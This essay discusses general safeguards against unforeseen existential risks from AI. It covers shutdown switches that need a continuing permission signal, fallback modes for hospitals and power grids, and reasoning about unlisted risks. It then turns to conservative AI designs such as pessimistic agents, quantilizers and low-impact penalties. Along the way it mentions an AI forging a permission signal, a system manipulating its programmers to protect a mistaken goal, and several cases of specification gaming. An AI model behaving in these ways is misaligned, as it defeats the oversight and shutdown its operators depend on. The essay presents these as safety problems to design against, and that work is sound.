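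Designers can sometimes create a safe state where none existed. An engine failure in space would normally strand a crew, but early Apollo missions flew to the Moon on a path that would bring them back to Earth if the engines failed on arrival. But the planners had to choose this path before launch.

A computer chip that runs AI models only while it keeps receiving a permission signal would work like an air brake. If the signal stopped because a regulator had withdrawn permission, a server had crashed or someone had cut a cable, the chip would stop too. It would therefore be failsafe in the strict sense with respect to a lost signal. Leveson describes an older version called a watchdog timer, which takes protective action unless the system keeps restarting it.

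A safeguard that relies on a continuing permission signal isn't failsafe if the signal continues when it should stop. The people responsible may keep sending permission because they have noticed nothing wrong, or an AI system may learn to forge the signal. Nuclear weapons designers face a related problem, since they want a weapon to remain inert unless someone intends to use it. Leveson explains that they require a signal so complex that a fire or an electrical fault is very unlikely to produce it by chance. A capable AI system could search for the right signal deliberately, which is much harder to design against than chance.

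The chip's safe state is "off", but turning it off may not be safe for the people who rely on it. Suppose the chip runs an AI system that hospitals use to manage patients' treatment and power companies use to balance supply and demand. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that relying on shared automated components can bring down several services. A common weakness can make the services fail under similar conditions, or the failure of one can contribute to the failure of another. A shutdown could do both, because the hospitals and power companies would lose the AI at the same moment, and the hospitals might then lose their electricity as well.

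Here the danger may require an instant response, while the services need a gradual one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a protocol that handles the two separately. If an AI system starts a clearly prohibited and dangerous action, external controls block it at once, without waiting for a model's judgement. The system then moves to a safe state, which varies by sector and need not mean switching everything off. In minor or doubtful cases, the controls suspend the action until someone has checked it. This is sensible for an AI system that makes a bad decision about one power line, but it helps less if the whole system is untrustworthy, because any part left running could also cause harm.

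The safe state for a system like that would have to let hospitals and grids work without the AI, though probably less well. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends keeping human fallbacks and practising operation in a degraded mode. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services while an AI system is interrupted. Carlucci and colleagues say developers should not deploy AI in ways that create dependencies preventing a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown.

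In nuclear engineering, a plant's "grace period" is how long it stays safe after an accident without anyone having to act. By analogy, a hospital that can manage on paper records for two days has a two-day grace period after its AI shuts down. Within that time, somebody has to restore the system or provide a replacement. Restoring it may be fine if the problem was a software fault, but if the AI itself was the danger, the hospital needs another way of working that it can keep up indefinitely.

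The grace period can also shrink without anyone deciding to shorten it. Staff who remember the old procedures retire, and managers remove equipment that no longer seems necessary. A shutdown that would have been an inconvenience one year could kill many people a few years later, even though the switch still works. Shutting down might still be better than letting an AI system cause human extinction, since "safe" only has to mean less dangerous than carrying on. But that comparison depends on whether people could restore essential services afterwards, which depends on hospitals and power companies that the switch's designers don't control.

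## The argument for general safeguards, premise by premise

Money that goes into a general safeguard can't also go into a remedy for a danger people already know about. Supporters of general safeguards therefore have to show that such measures deserve some of the budget. Their argument has four premises:

1. Unlisted pathways carry a real share of the existential risk from AI.
2. Targeted safeguards do little about that share.
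3. Some general safeguards reduce it.
4. At the margin, the reduction is worth its cost.

"At the margin" means the last premise is about how to spend the next sum of money, not the whole budget. Someone could accept all four premises and still want most of the money spent on targeted work.

### Small estimates and hidden flaws

The typical specialist in the 2020 survey assigned 20% of the probability to "other scenarios", and engineers' lists of failures have often missed much of the danger. A sceptic can reply that the survey respondents may only have been admitting that they hadn't thought of everything, and that whatever they missed could be harmless.

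Ignorance can still be a good reason to raise an estimate of risk, at least when the estimate is very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't, the overall chance is:

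P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even a reader who is 90% sure that this correction is mistaken should end up at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

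A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the chance of one way the collider could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

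The collider had been running for five years when the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The safety case used the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flawed argument. An error in planning a 1954 American nuclear test did cause harm. The designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

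For AI, the assumption that the list of pathways covers everything important might be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company shows its safeguards leave a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe through the listed pathways. If there is a 10% chance that the list omits something important, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, the possible omission adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, which is 20 times the company's figure.

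This reasoning is much less useful to someone who already thinks the risk is high. Ord and colleagues say allowing for a flawed argument might move an estimate of around 10% only to 10.001%. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than estimated. The correction raises a one-in-a-billion estimate only because that estimate could hardly be lower. The formula therefore gives the first premise little support today, when many specialists already consider AI dangerous. It will matter more if developers ever claim to have addressed all the known dangers.

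A second argument for safety helps if it doesn't depend on the first. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, they argued first that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. They had another argument in case that was wrong, and a third, based on the survival of dense stars, in case both were wrong. A general safeguard can serve as a similar backup in a safety plan. It is meant for cases where the list of anticipated risks is wrong, so it should depend on that list as little as possible.

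For now, the first premise rests on expert opinion and the record of other technologies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people making decisions about risk often have nothing better. It compares AI to the Challenger launch, for which engineers had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so somebody has to decide using whatever rough probabilities are available.

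### What targeted work leaves behind

An example with invented numbers shows how the second premise affects a budget. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10%, with 8 points from listed pathways and 2 from unlisted ones. Two targeted programmes then halve the listed risk in turn, from 8 points to 4 and then to 2, which brings the total down to 4%. The unlisted pathways' share of the total rises from a fifth to half, although they still contribute 2 points.

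A general measure that cuts every pathway by a quarter would then lower the total to 3%. A third halving of the listed risk would do exactly the same. Whether the general measure is the better purchase depends on how much targeted work has already been successful:

| Targeted halvings so far | Listed risk | Unlisted risk | Total | Points saved by another halving | Points saved by the general measure |
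|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If every programme costs the same, a planner should pay for two targeted programmes before considering the general measure. Each halving probably costs more than the last, because people do the easy work first, so the general measure may become competitive sooner. The choice also depends on the starting split. If unlisted pathways carried 5 of the 10 points, the general measure and the first targeted programme would each save 2.5 points.

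The example assumes that the general measure works equally well on pathways nobody has listed. If it cuts the risk from listed pathways by 25% but from unlisted ones by only 10%, the total after two halvings falls from 4% to 3.3%, and another targeted programme would be the better choice. If it does nothing about unlisted pathways, the total still falls to 3.5%, because general safeguards also work on listed ones. A planner could reasonably adopt the measure for that reason alone, without accepting any claim about unlisted pathways.

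The main objection to the second premise is that work aimed at one risk often protects against others, as NASA's inspections of the Shuttle did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly expect general safety norms, which organisations adopt to prevent foreseeable accidents, to reduce unforeseen risks too. In AI, monitoring that a company installs to catch a model copying itself to outside computers might also catch a thief stealing the model.

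The answer changes if targeted programmes also reduce the unlisted risk, even modestly. Suppose each targeted halving also cuts the unlisted risk by a fifth. After two halvings, the unlisted risk falls to 1.28 points and the total to 3.28%. The general measure would then reduce the total risk by 0.82 points, while a third targeted programme would reduce it by about 1.26.

The amount of spillover depends on the remedy. Checks on DNA orders have very little, but securing a data centre helps against several kinds of intruder. The second premise is therefore true of some targeted safeguards and false of others. When two remedies for a known danger are about equally good, planners can choose the one that relies less on the details of that danger, which may be the cheapest general protection available.

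### Putting a number on "something else"

The example gave unlisted pathways 2 points of risk and assumed that a measure would cut that risk by some fraction. A critic of the third premise will ask where either number came from. It seems impossible to say how likely a pathway is if we can't say what it is, let alone how well a safeguard would work against it.

Philosophers call a hypothesis such as "something that isn't on the list" a catch-all. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) collects several versions of the critic's complaint. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and Henderson and colleagues saw "no particularly principled way" to set it. Standard Bayesian theory represents a rational person's beliefs as probabilities and updates them on new evidence. Many critics think the theory has to include a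 catch-all to describe how people come to think of new possibilities, and they conclude that something must be wrong with the theory.

De Canson defends both the theory and the catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson thinks that learning about short stories lets this person make a finer distinction within what was already possible, even though it looks like adding a possibility from outside everything they had considered. If this is right, their beliefs always had room for short stories, although they had no name for them.

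Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take a middle position. They doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of every possibility she is unaware of. But a person can suspect that she has left something out and treat the missing possibilities as a rough class that she may be able to describe later. They call this a subjective catch-all and consider it fairly ordinary. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing possibilities such as collisions and swooping magpies.

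Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour it in every situation she can describe and still reject it because of the ones she can't. To put invented numbers on this, suppose geoengineering is worth +10 if one of the situations she knows about occurs, which has a probability of 90%, and −200 otherwise. Its expected value is:

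0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11

The −200 need not be arbitrary. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she could base her judgement on earlier technologies, whose unforeseen effects have included serious disruption to nature and society. Planners can similarly use the record of AI to ask how often earlier lists of dangers left something out and how much the omissions mattered. But the example also shows that a catch-all can count against a proposal, and a complicated new safeguard is itself a new technology with unforeseen effects.

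Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency test called Awareness Reflection. Someone who expects to learn of new possibilities should already hold the beliefs that, on average, she expects to hold afterwards. Suppose she gives sunshine tomorrow 40%, cloud 40% and "some other weather" 20%. If she expects that learning what the other weather is will, on average, raise its probability to 30%, she should give it 30% now. Otherwise she is ignoring the judgement of a future self who is just like her but knows about more possibilities, and a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets that guaranteed her a loss.

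The same test applies to a planner who assigns 5% of the risk to pathways missing from today's list, but expects to assign them 15% once researchers have described them. She should already assign them 15%. Passing the test doesn't show that 15% is correct, because someone who expected to stay at 1% would also pass. The test also doesn't apply if learning about new possibilities would change how she reasons. Steele and Stefánsson find no general rule for how a newly discovered possibility should change her other beliefs. It may barely affect them or overturn them.

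So a planner can reason about a catch-all for unlisted risk, and past experience gives some guide to its size. But the third premise also requires the planner to know whether a safeguard would raise or lower that risk.

### Measures that work in many futures

Robust decision-making is one way to manage with less knowledge. Planners look for a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, instead of estimating the probability of every future and choosing the plan with the best average result. They don't need to agree on how likely each future is.

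Steele and Stefánsson describe two related methods. In scenario planning, people pick the factors that most affect the outcome and combine their extreme values. Climate researchers, for example, have built scenarios of future emissions based on population change and the speed and direction of technological change. In scenario discovery, a computer model generates hundreds to millions of possible futures and sorts them into groups that people can examine. Planners could use scenario discovery to test an emergency AI shutdown by varying how fast the danger spreads, how many copies of the system exist and how much hospitals depend on it. They would learn which combinations make the shutdown fail, even if nobody had worked out how each one could come about.

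Neither method can vary a factor that nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson think it can still be reasonable to aim for coverage so wide that later discoveries only fill in details and don't change the best choice. For example, lifeboat builders wouldn't need to change their design if they learned of a new way for ships to leak, but they would if they learned that the sea can catch fire.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, doubts that this kind of robustness is enough when the goal is to do the most good overall. Roughly, DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence across the cosmos, would judge it better. DiGiovanni holds that our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason for any pair of actions, partly because of possibilities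 we haven't thought of, and concludes that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

The worked example shows how this could happen on a small scale. After the two targeted programmes, the general measure takes half a point off the listed risk. Suppose its effect on the unlisted risk could reasonably be anything from a one-point reduction to a one-point increase. Its overall effect could then range from lowering the total risk by 1.5 points to raising it by 0.5. DiGiovanni would ask what justifies a planner in taking the midpoint and calling the measure beneficial. On this view, one option is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details.

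DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from having evidence that they cancel out exactly. Each newly discovered consideration would also change what we should expect of those still undiscovered, and we have no reason to expect the balance to hold after that. A rule of thumb's past success is not enough to justify using it here unless we can explain why it should also work for consequences on this scale.

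DiGiovanni lists a dozen or so published objections. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness is no more fundamental a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. Richard Ngo argues that the reasoning proves too much, because people run companies and choose careers without precise models or a full list of possibilities, and presumably they aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that everyday problems are simpler, and that we can often trust our judgement about them because we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases.

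This answer is more compatible with general safeguards than the conclusion suggests. Engineers understand what happens to a computer when its power fails, and relief agencies have a long record of feeding people after very different disasters. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our judgement under such conditions. Such knowledge is much harder to claim for a measure meant to preserve human influence for thousands of years, or for its effects on civilisations that don't yet exist.

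Most governments also have a narrower goal than maximising value across the cosmos. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next 50 years and keep control of their institutions can ignore most of the consequences that trouble DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni also says that other values and moral rules can still guide action. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends beginning with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of estimating its effect on everyone's welfare.

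For the narrower goal, a planner needs a reason to think that the general measure would not make unknown dangers too much worse, but she doesn't need a precise figure for its effect on them. In the example, the measure lowers the total risk unless it raises the unlisted part by more than half a point, or a quarter of its size. A reason to think that any increase would stay below that limit is easier to find for stored food than for a remote switch that controls every advanced AI system. The third premise is strong for some measures and weak for others, so supporters have to defend it one measure at a time.

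### Which layer to pay for

A safeguard can be effective and still be a poor use of money. To compare ways of spending it, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues go back to the chance of extinction as a product of the three layers' failure rates:

p = c × g × e

Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e.

If c is 50%, g is 20% and e is 10%, then p is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers p to 0.5%. But lowering c by five percentage points, to 45%, brings p down only to 0.9%, while lowering e by the same amount, to 5%, brings it down to 0.5%. Planners should therefore compare how many times their money could halve each factor, rather than how many percentage points it could remove.

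Sometimes little can be done to lower one of the factors. A large asteroid that hits the Earth does global damage almost at once, so g is close to 100% and money for response would be largely wasted. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food for afterwards. For an unlisted danger from AI, c is probably the hard factor to lower, because beyond good safety habits and searches for new dangers, nobody knows what to prevent. People can lower g and e without knowing how the trouble will start. By this reasoning, many of the best general safeguards should be measures for response and resilience.

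Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that when money can improve prevention, response and resilience, all three layers should be funded because each has diminishing returns. The first spending on prevention buys the easy improvements, and eventually another dollar would do more good in response or resilience. But this holds only for a fairly large budget. A small budget may run out while the best layer still has easy improvements left, in which case it should all go to that layer.

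The model also leaves out how the layers affect one another. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic could weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment, or they could incidentally hinder terrorists. Layers can also fail together. The model covers how to divide money between the layers for one danger, or for a fixed group of dangers, but not how to divide it between different dangers.

Another objection is that the earlier layers are needed more often. With the same probabilities as before, 100 dangers lead on average to 50 catastrophes, of which 10 become global and one ends in extinction. Halving c prevents 25 catastrophes, five of which would have become global. Halving g prevents none of the 50 but stops five from becoming global. Halving e does neither. All three changes reduce extinctions equally, but only the first two help with disasters that humanity would have survived.

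This objection doesn't affect the formula, which covers only extinction, but it matters for a real government, which also wants to avoid smaller disasters and should lean towards prevention, then response. The objection is strongest against measures such as underground refuges, which may be useful only in the very worst case. It is weaker against emergency shutdown, which companies could use in ordinary accidents, and food stocks, which help in ordinary famines.

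Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also distinguish measures against a single danger, measures against a class of dangers, and measures that reduce underlying "risk factors". A risk factor weakens the defences but is not itself a threat of extinction. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, for example, a terrorist attack at one airport led controllers to divert flights to another, which became so crowded that aircraft had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Two of them collided there. Better security at the first airport or more space at the second might have prevented the crash, although neither measure is aimed at collisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question which of the three kinds of measure would make the best use of additional money. The fourth premise is therefore unsettled even among researchers who take general measures seriously.

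### Broad and targeted efforts

People who want to improve the distant future have had a similar debate. Beckstead (2013) asked in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* whether to focus on specific challenges humanity will face or on its capacity to handle many possible challenges.

*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on this debate, collects several thought experiments that favour the broad approach. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a story about a telephone and wants people in the future to have one. He knows too little about how it might work to draft useful designs, so he would do better to become a teacher or defend the freedom to do science. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who would almost certainly have failed to pick the specific issue that mattered most two centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom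 and good institutions would help. Gwern Branwen suggests that an Englishman in 1500 who devoted his life to preventing extinction would have spent his time studying the Devil and the Apocalypse.

Toby Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the 20th century, so targeted efforts now have specific risks to work on that didn't exist in 1500 or 1800. He adds that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so an extra dollar probably does more good in targeted work, even for people who disagree about the merits of the two approaches.

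Ord's point about funding is a good argument against paying for one more school to reduce the risk from AI. It works less well against general failsafes, because an effort can be broad in two ways. It can reduce risk along many causal paths, and it can need many steps to have its effect. Education is broad in both ways. An emergency shutdown could also work against many dangers, but it would need only a few steps. The world spends far less on shutting down AI systems, or on keeping hospitals running without them, than it does on education, so general failsafes may be as neglected as the targeted work Ord prefers.

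The historical examples don't give failsafes much direct support either. They show that people have been bad at predicting specific problems, which favours preparing for a range of them. But teaching and peace were good for people in 1800 whatever happened later. A failsafe that is never used may have no such benefits, so the case for building one depends more on the size of the risk.

### Can a catch-all justify anything?

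If an unknown danger justifies building a shutdown system, it might also justify almost anything else. Someone could demand any sacrifice by claiming that "something" may destroy the world without it. Writers on existential risk call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a loss so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration.

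*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the problem isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair reason to take the overall risk seriously, but the value of a safeguard depends on how much it changes the risk, and that change can be tiny even when the risk is not. If a measure lowers a 10% risk by one part in a billion, the size of the risk is not enough to justify the measure.

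Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. DiGiovanni rejects this kind of cancelling for decisions that affect the whole future. The two positions are compatible because there are no reasons on either side about the pencil, while AI policy involves many reasons on both sides that need not balance.

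Supporters of a general safeguard don't have to describe the danger, but they should explain how the safeguard would work, either by naming what it protects or by naming something that many dangers depend on and the safeguard would block. Cutting the power to a data centre meets this test, but "slow everything down in case something happens" doesn't unless someone explains what people would do with the extra time.

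Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that research on existential risk still lacks sound methods for dealing with uncertainty, and that governments or others could misuse it to justify dangerous exceptional measures. Unidentified dangers would be especially easy to misuse this way, because nobody could ever show that they had passed. A government might, for example, introduce permanent mass surveillance on the grounds that any danger, known or unknown, will probably involve someone doing something visible.

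Requiring a mechanism doesn't rule out mass surveillance, since watching everyone probably would stop some dangerous people. The case against it has to come from the other side of the fourth premise, the downsides. These include the chance that a government with such powers would keep them for good, leaving everyone else with no realistic way to regain control over the future. That would itself be an existential catastrophe, and it should be weighed against the dangers the surveillance was supposed to prevent.

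## Limits built into the AI system itself

Developers could guard against harm by changing how AI systems choose what to do, rather than by watching everyone who might misuse them. The simplest way is to express a system's goal as a score and subtract points for every harm they can think of, such as deceiving its operators or blocking its off switch. But a harmful plan that nobody thought to penalise keeps its full score, and a system that searches widely for high scores may well find it.

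Fairly weak systems already find such plans. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an AI in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same speed boost and never finished the race.

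Adding penalties for deception doesn't remove an AI system's reason to deceive. Suppose programmers have given a system the wrong goal and may want to correct it. The system can better achieve that goal if they believe it is right, so a penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that their definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that never searches for ways to manipulate its programmers.

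Researchers have proposed several designs that don't need a list of harms. The system could avoid causing anything unprecedented, stay close to what trusted people would do, keep all its effects small, or let people switch it off.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that assumes the worst about its surroundings. It is a reinforcement learner, which means that it takes actions, receives rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It has a large set of world-models, each a hypothesis about what its actions lead to, and it updates their probabilities as it observes more. It chooses what to do in three steps:

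1. Keep the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, find the model in that set under which the plan earns the least.
3. Choose the plan whose worst case is best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual way of running a factory earns 6 under every model. A new method earns 10 under model A, which has a probability of 90%, and nothing under model B, which has a probability of 8%. The new method earns more on average, about 9. But an agent with β at 95% has to keep both models, so it counts the new method as worth nothing and stays with the usual one. With β at 85%, it would keep only model A and switch to the new method.

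An agent like this might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a procedure known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan is worth nothing in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If heads earns twice the reward of tails and the mentor picks between them at random with equal odds, the agent learns to pick heads more often than the mentor does.

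Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event, E, and imagine a doom model that matches the real world exactly except that all reward stops for good once E happens. Until then, the agent's observations fit the doom model as well as they fit the truth, so it can never rule the doom model out. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set, and any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least:

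1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the doom model. If w is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 for a 99% guarantee.

Nobody has to describe E, or even recognise it when it happens. The proof also implies that the same value of β covers every event whose doom model started with a probability of at least w. For a single AI agent, this is about as close as theory has come to a safeguard against unlisted dangers. The theorem is about events that have never happened, such as existential catastrophes.

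The assumptions are demanding, starting with the requirement that the agent's models include a correct model of the real world. Cohen and Hutter allow for this by including every model that a program could run within chosen limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to identify E from the agent's record of actions and observations, within slightly tighter limits. Complicated events tend to have a smaller w, so they need a β closer to 1. An agent with so many models would need far too much computation to be built, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

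The main objection to the design itself is that it can prevent beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. Unless the mentor took the step, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid causing anything unprecedented, including the first cure for a disease as well as the first extinction. The theorem also doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so it gives no protection from a careless or malicious mentor.

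Language model researchers have borrowed the general idea. A model can write many answers to a question and let a second model, called a reward model, pick the one with the highest score. But the reward model is reliable only for ordinary answers, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one will score well for bad reasons. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowered the scores of unusual answers. On a set of school maths problems, the reward model alone picked a correct answer 79.3% of the time at best, but only 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the adjustment, it picked a correct answer from 512 candidates 81.1% of the time. This form of pessimism takes little compute and works on a small model, but Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the experiment tested only maths answers, where mistakes are far less serious than a catastrophe.

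### Staying close to what trusted people would do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2015) is an AI design that relies on the fact that people rarely do anything catastrophic in the course of ordinary work. It starts with a trusted distribution, which is a list of possible actions with the probability that, for example, a careful person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top 1% for a 0.01-quantilizer), and chooses at random from what is left. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer and could do so by giving people some other fatal illness. The trusted distribution would make that plan extremely unlikely.

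Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, on any scale that never goes below zero. Adding up over all actions (Σ means "the sum of") gives a limit on the expected harm:

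Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a trusted person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would cause it at most one time in 10,000. The derivation doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the limit holds for every harm, including those nobody has thought of. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected score within this limit.

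Subtracting points for unusual actions doesn't make an agent safe if it then picks the highest-scoring action. *When to use quantilization* explains that such an agent always settles on one action, and all the hidden harm could lie in that action. Choosing at random prevents this by spreading the probability across actions.

The protection weakens as designers demand better performance. If only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to solve it reliably. The upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The one-in-a-million figure was also invented. Nobody knows how often ordinary human actions, carried out by an AI system, would lead to an existential catastrophe.

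The limit applies to a single choice, but an AI agent may make thousands. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is 63%. Under the trusted distribution, it would be about 1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured how rare behaviour adds up in language models, using 313 harmful requests. Collecting 10,000 answers to each request multiplied the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by between six and 60.

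A disaster that requires several choices is harder to limit. Suppose it happens only if the system makes two particular kinds of choice in a row, and each kind makes up the top 1% of its ranking. A trusted person would make both one time in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer always chooses from the top 1%, so it would make both every time. For n linked choices, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ, which is a million for three choices when q is 0.01.

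Designers could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead of single steps, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. This would require a trusted distribution over whole plans, but people have carried out far fewer long plans than single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* provides an efficient method for sequences of decisions, but it assumes that hidden harm is a penalty that adds up over the steps. That assumption may not hold for harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

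Limiting the harm also doesn't guarantee that the system does more good than harm. Suppose an ordinary action does 10 units of harm and 11 units of good, all of which the system's score leaves out. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the harm to 1,000 and do none of the good. Carey proves that if the effects left out of the score can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the trusted people keeps any guarantee.

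Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a system that maximised its score learned to trap the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation on only one and did somewhat worse on the other two. If imitation works well enough for a task, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of using a quantilizer.

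Language model developers use a similar method. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards, penalising it for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all the most advanced language models worked this way at the time, and described quantilizing as a closely related approach.

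Cohen and colleagues also found a weakness in this limit. The original model only predicts what people would do, and in an unfamiliar situation even a good predictor lacks the evidence to rule much out. If it gives a probability of one in 1,000 to an action people would never take, a 0.01-quantilizer based on it could take that action up to 10% of the time. For an idealised predictor, they prove that once something unprecedented has happened, a system can collect nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a small penalty. Adding training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. When they trained a language model in this way, it exploited the predictor much as the theory suggests, and they called the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose basing the limit on an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but, as with the pessimistic agent, the full version needs too much computation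 to test.

### Penalising large effects

A low-impact design penalises an AI system for any large change to the world, so its designers don't have to say which changes are bad. Seizing power or releasing a pathogen would change the world enormously, whereas booking a flight would change it very little. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed several ways to define low impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as having the system do its task and "nothing else", but say that a formal definition has proved elusive.

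Counting every change in the world won't work, because moving a cup of coffee also moves trillions of molecules. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures changes in what the system would be able to do. Its designers give it some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Let Vᵢ(a) be how well it could achieve extra goal i after taking action a, and Vᵢ(0) how well it could do so after doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula, which in this notation is:

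penalty = Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(0)| / Σ Vᵢ(0)

adjusted score = reward − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose it has three extra goals and could achieve 10 points on each after doing nothing. Answering a customer's question earns a reward of 5 and raises one of the three to 11, so the penalty is 1/30. Taking over the company's computers earns 8 and raises all three to 50, so the penalty is 4. If λ is 2, the adjusted scores are about 4.9 and 0, so the system answers the question.

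The method works because power is useful for almost any goal, so the extra goals needn't resemble what people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes experiments in small grid worlds where the system behaved cautiously and still did its task, even when the extra goals were random.

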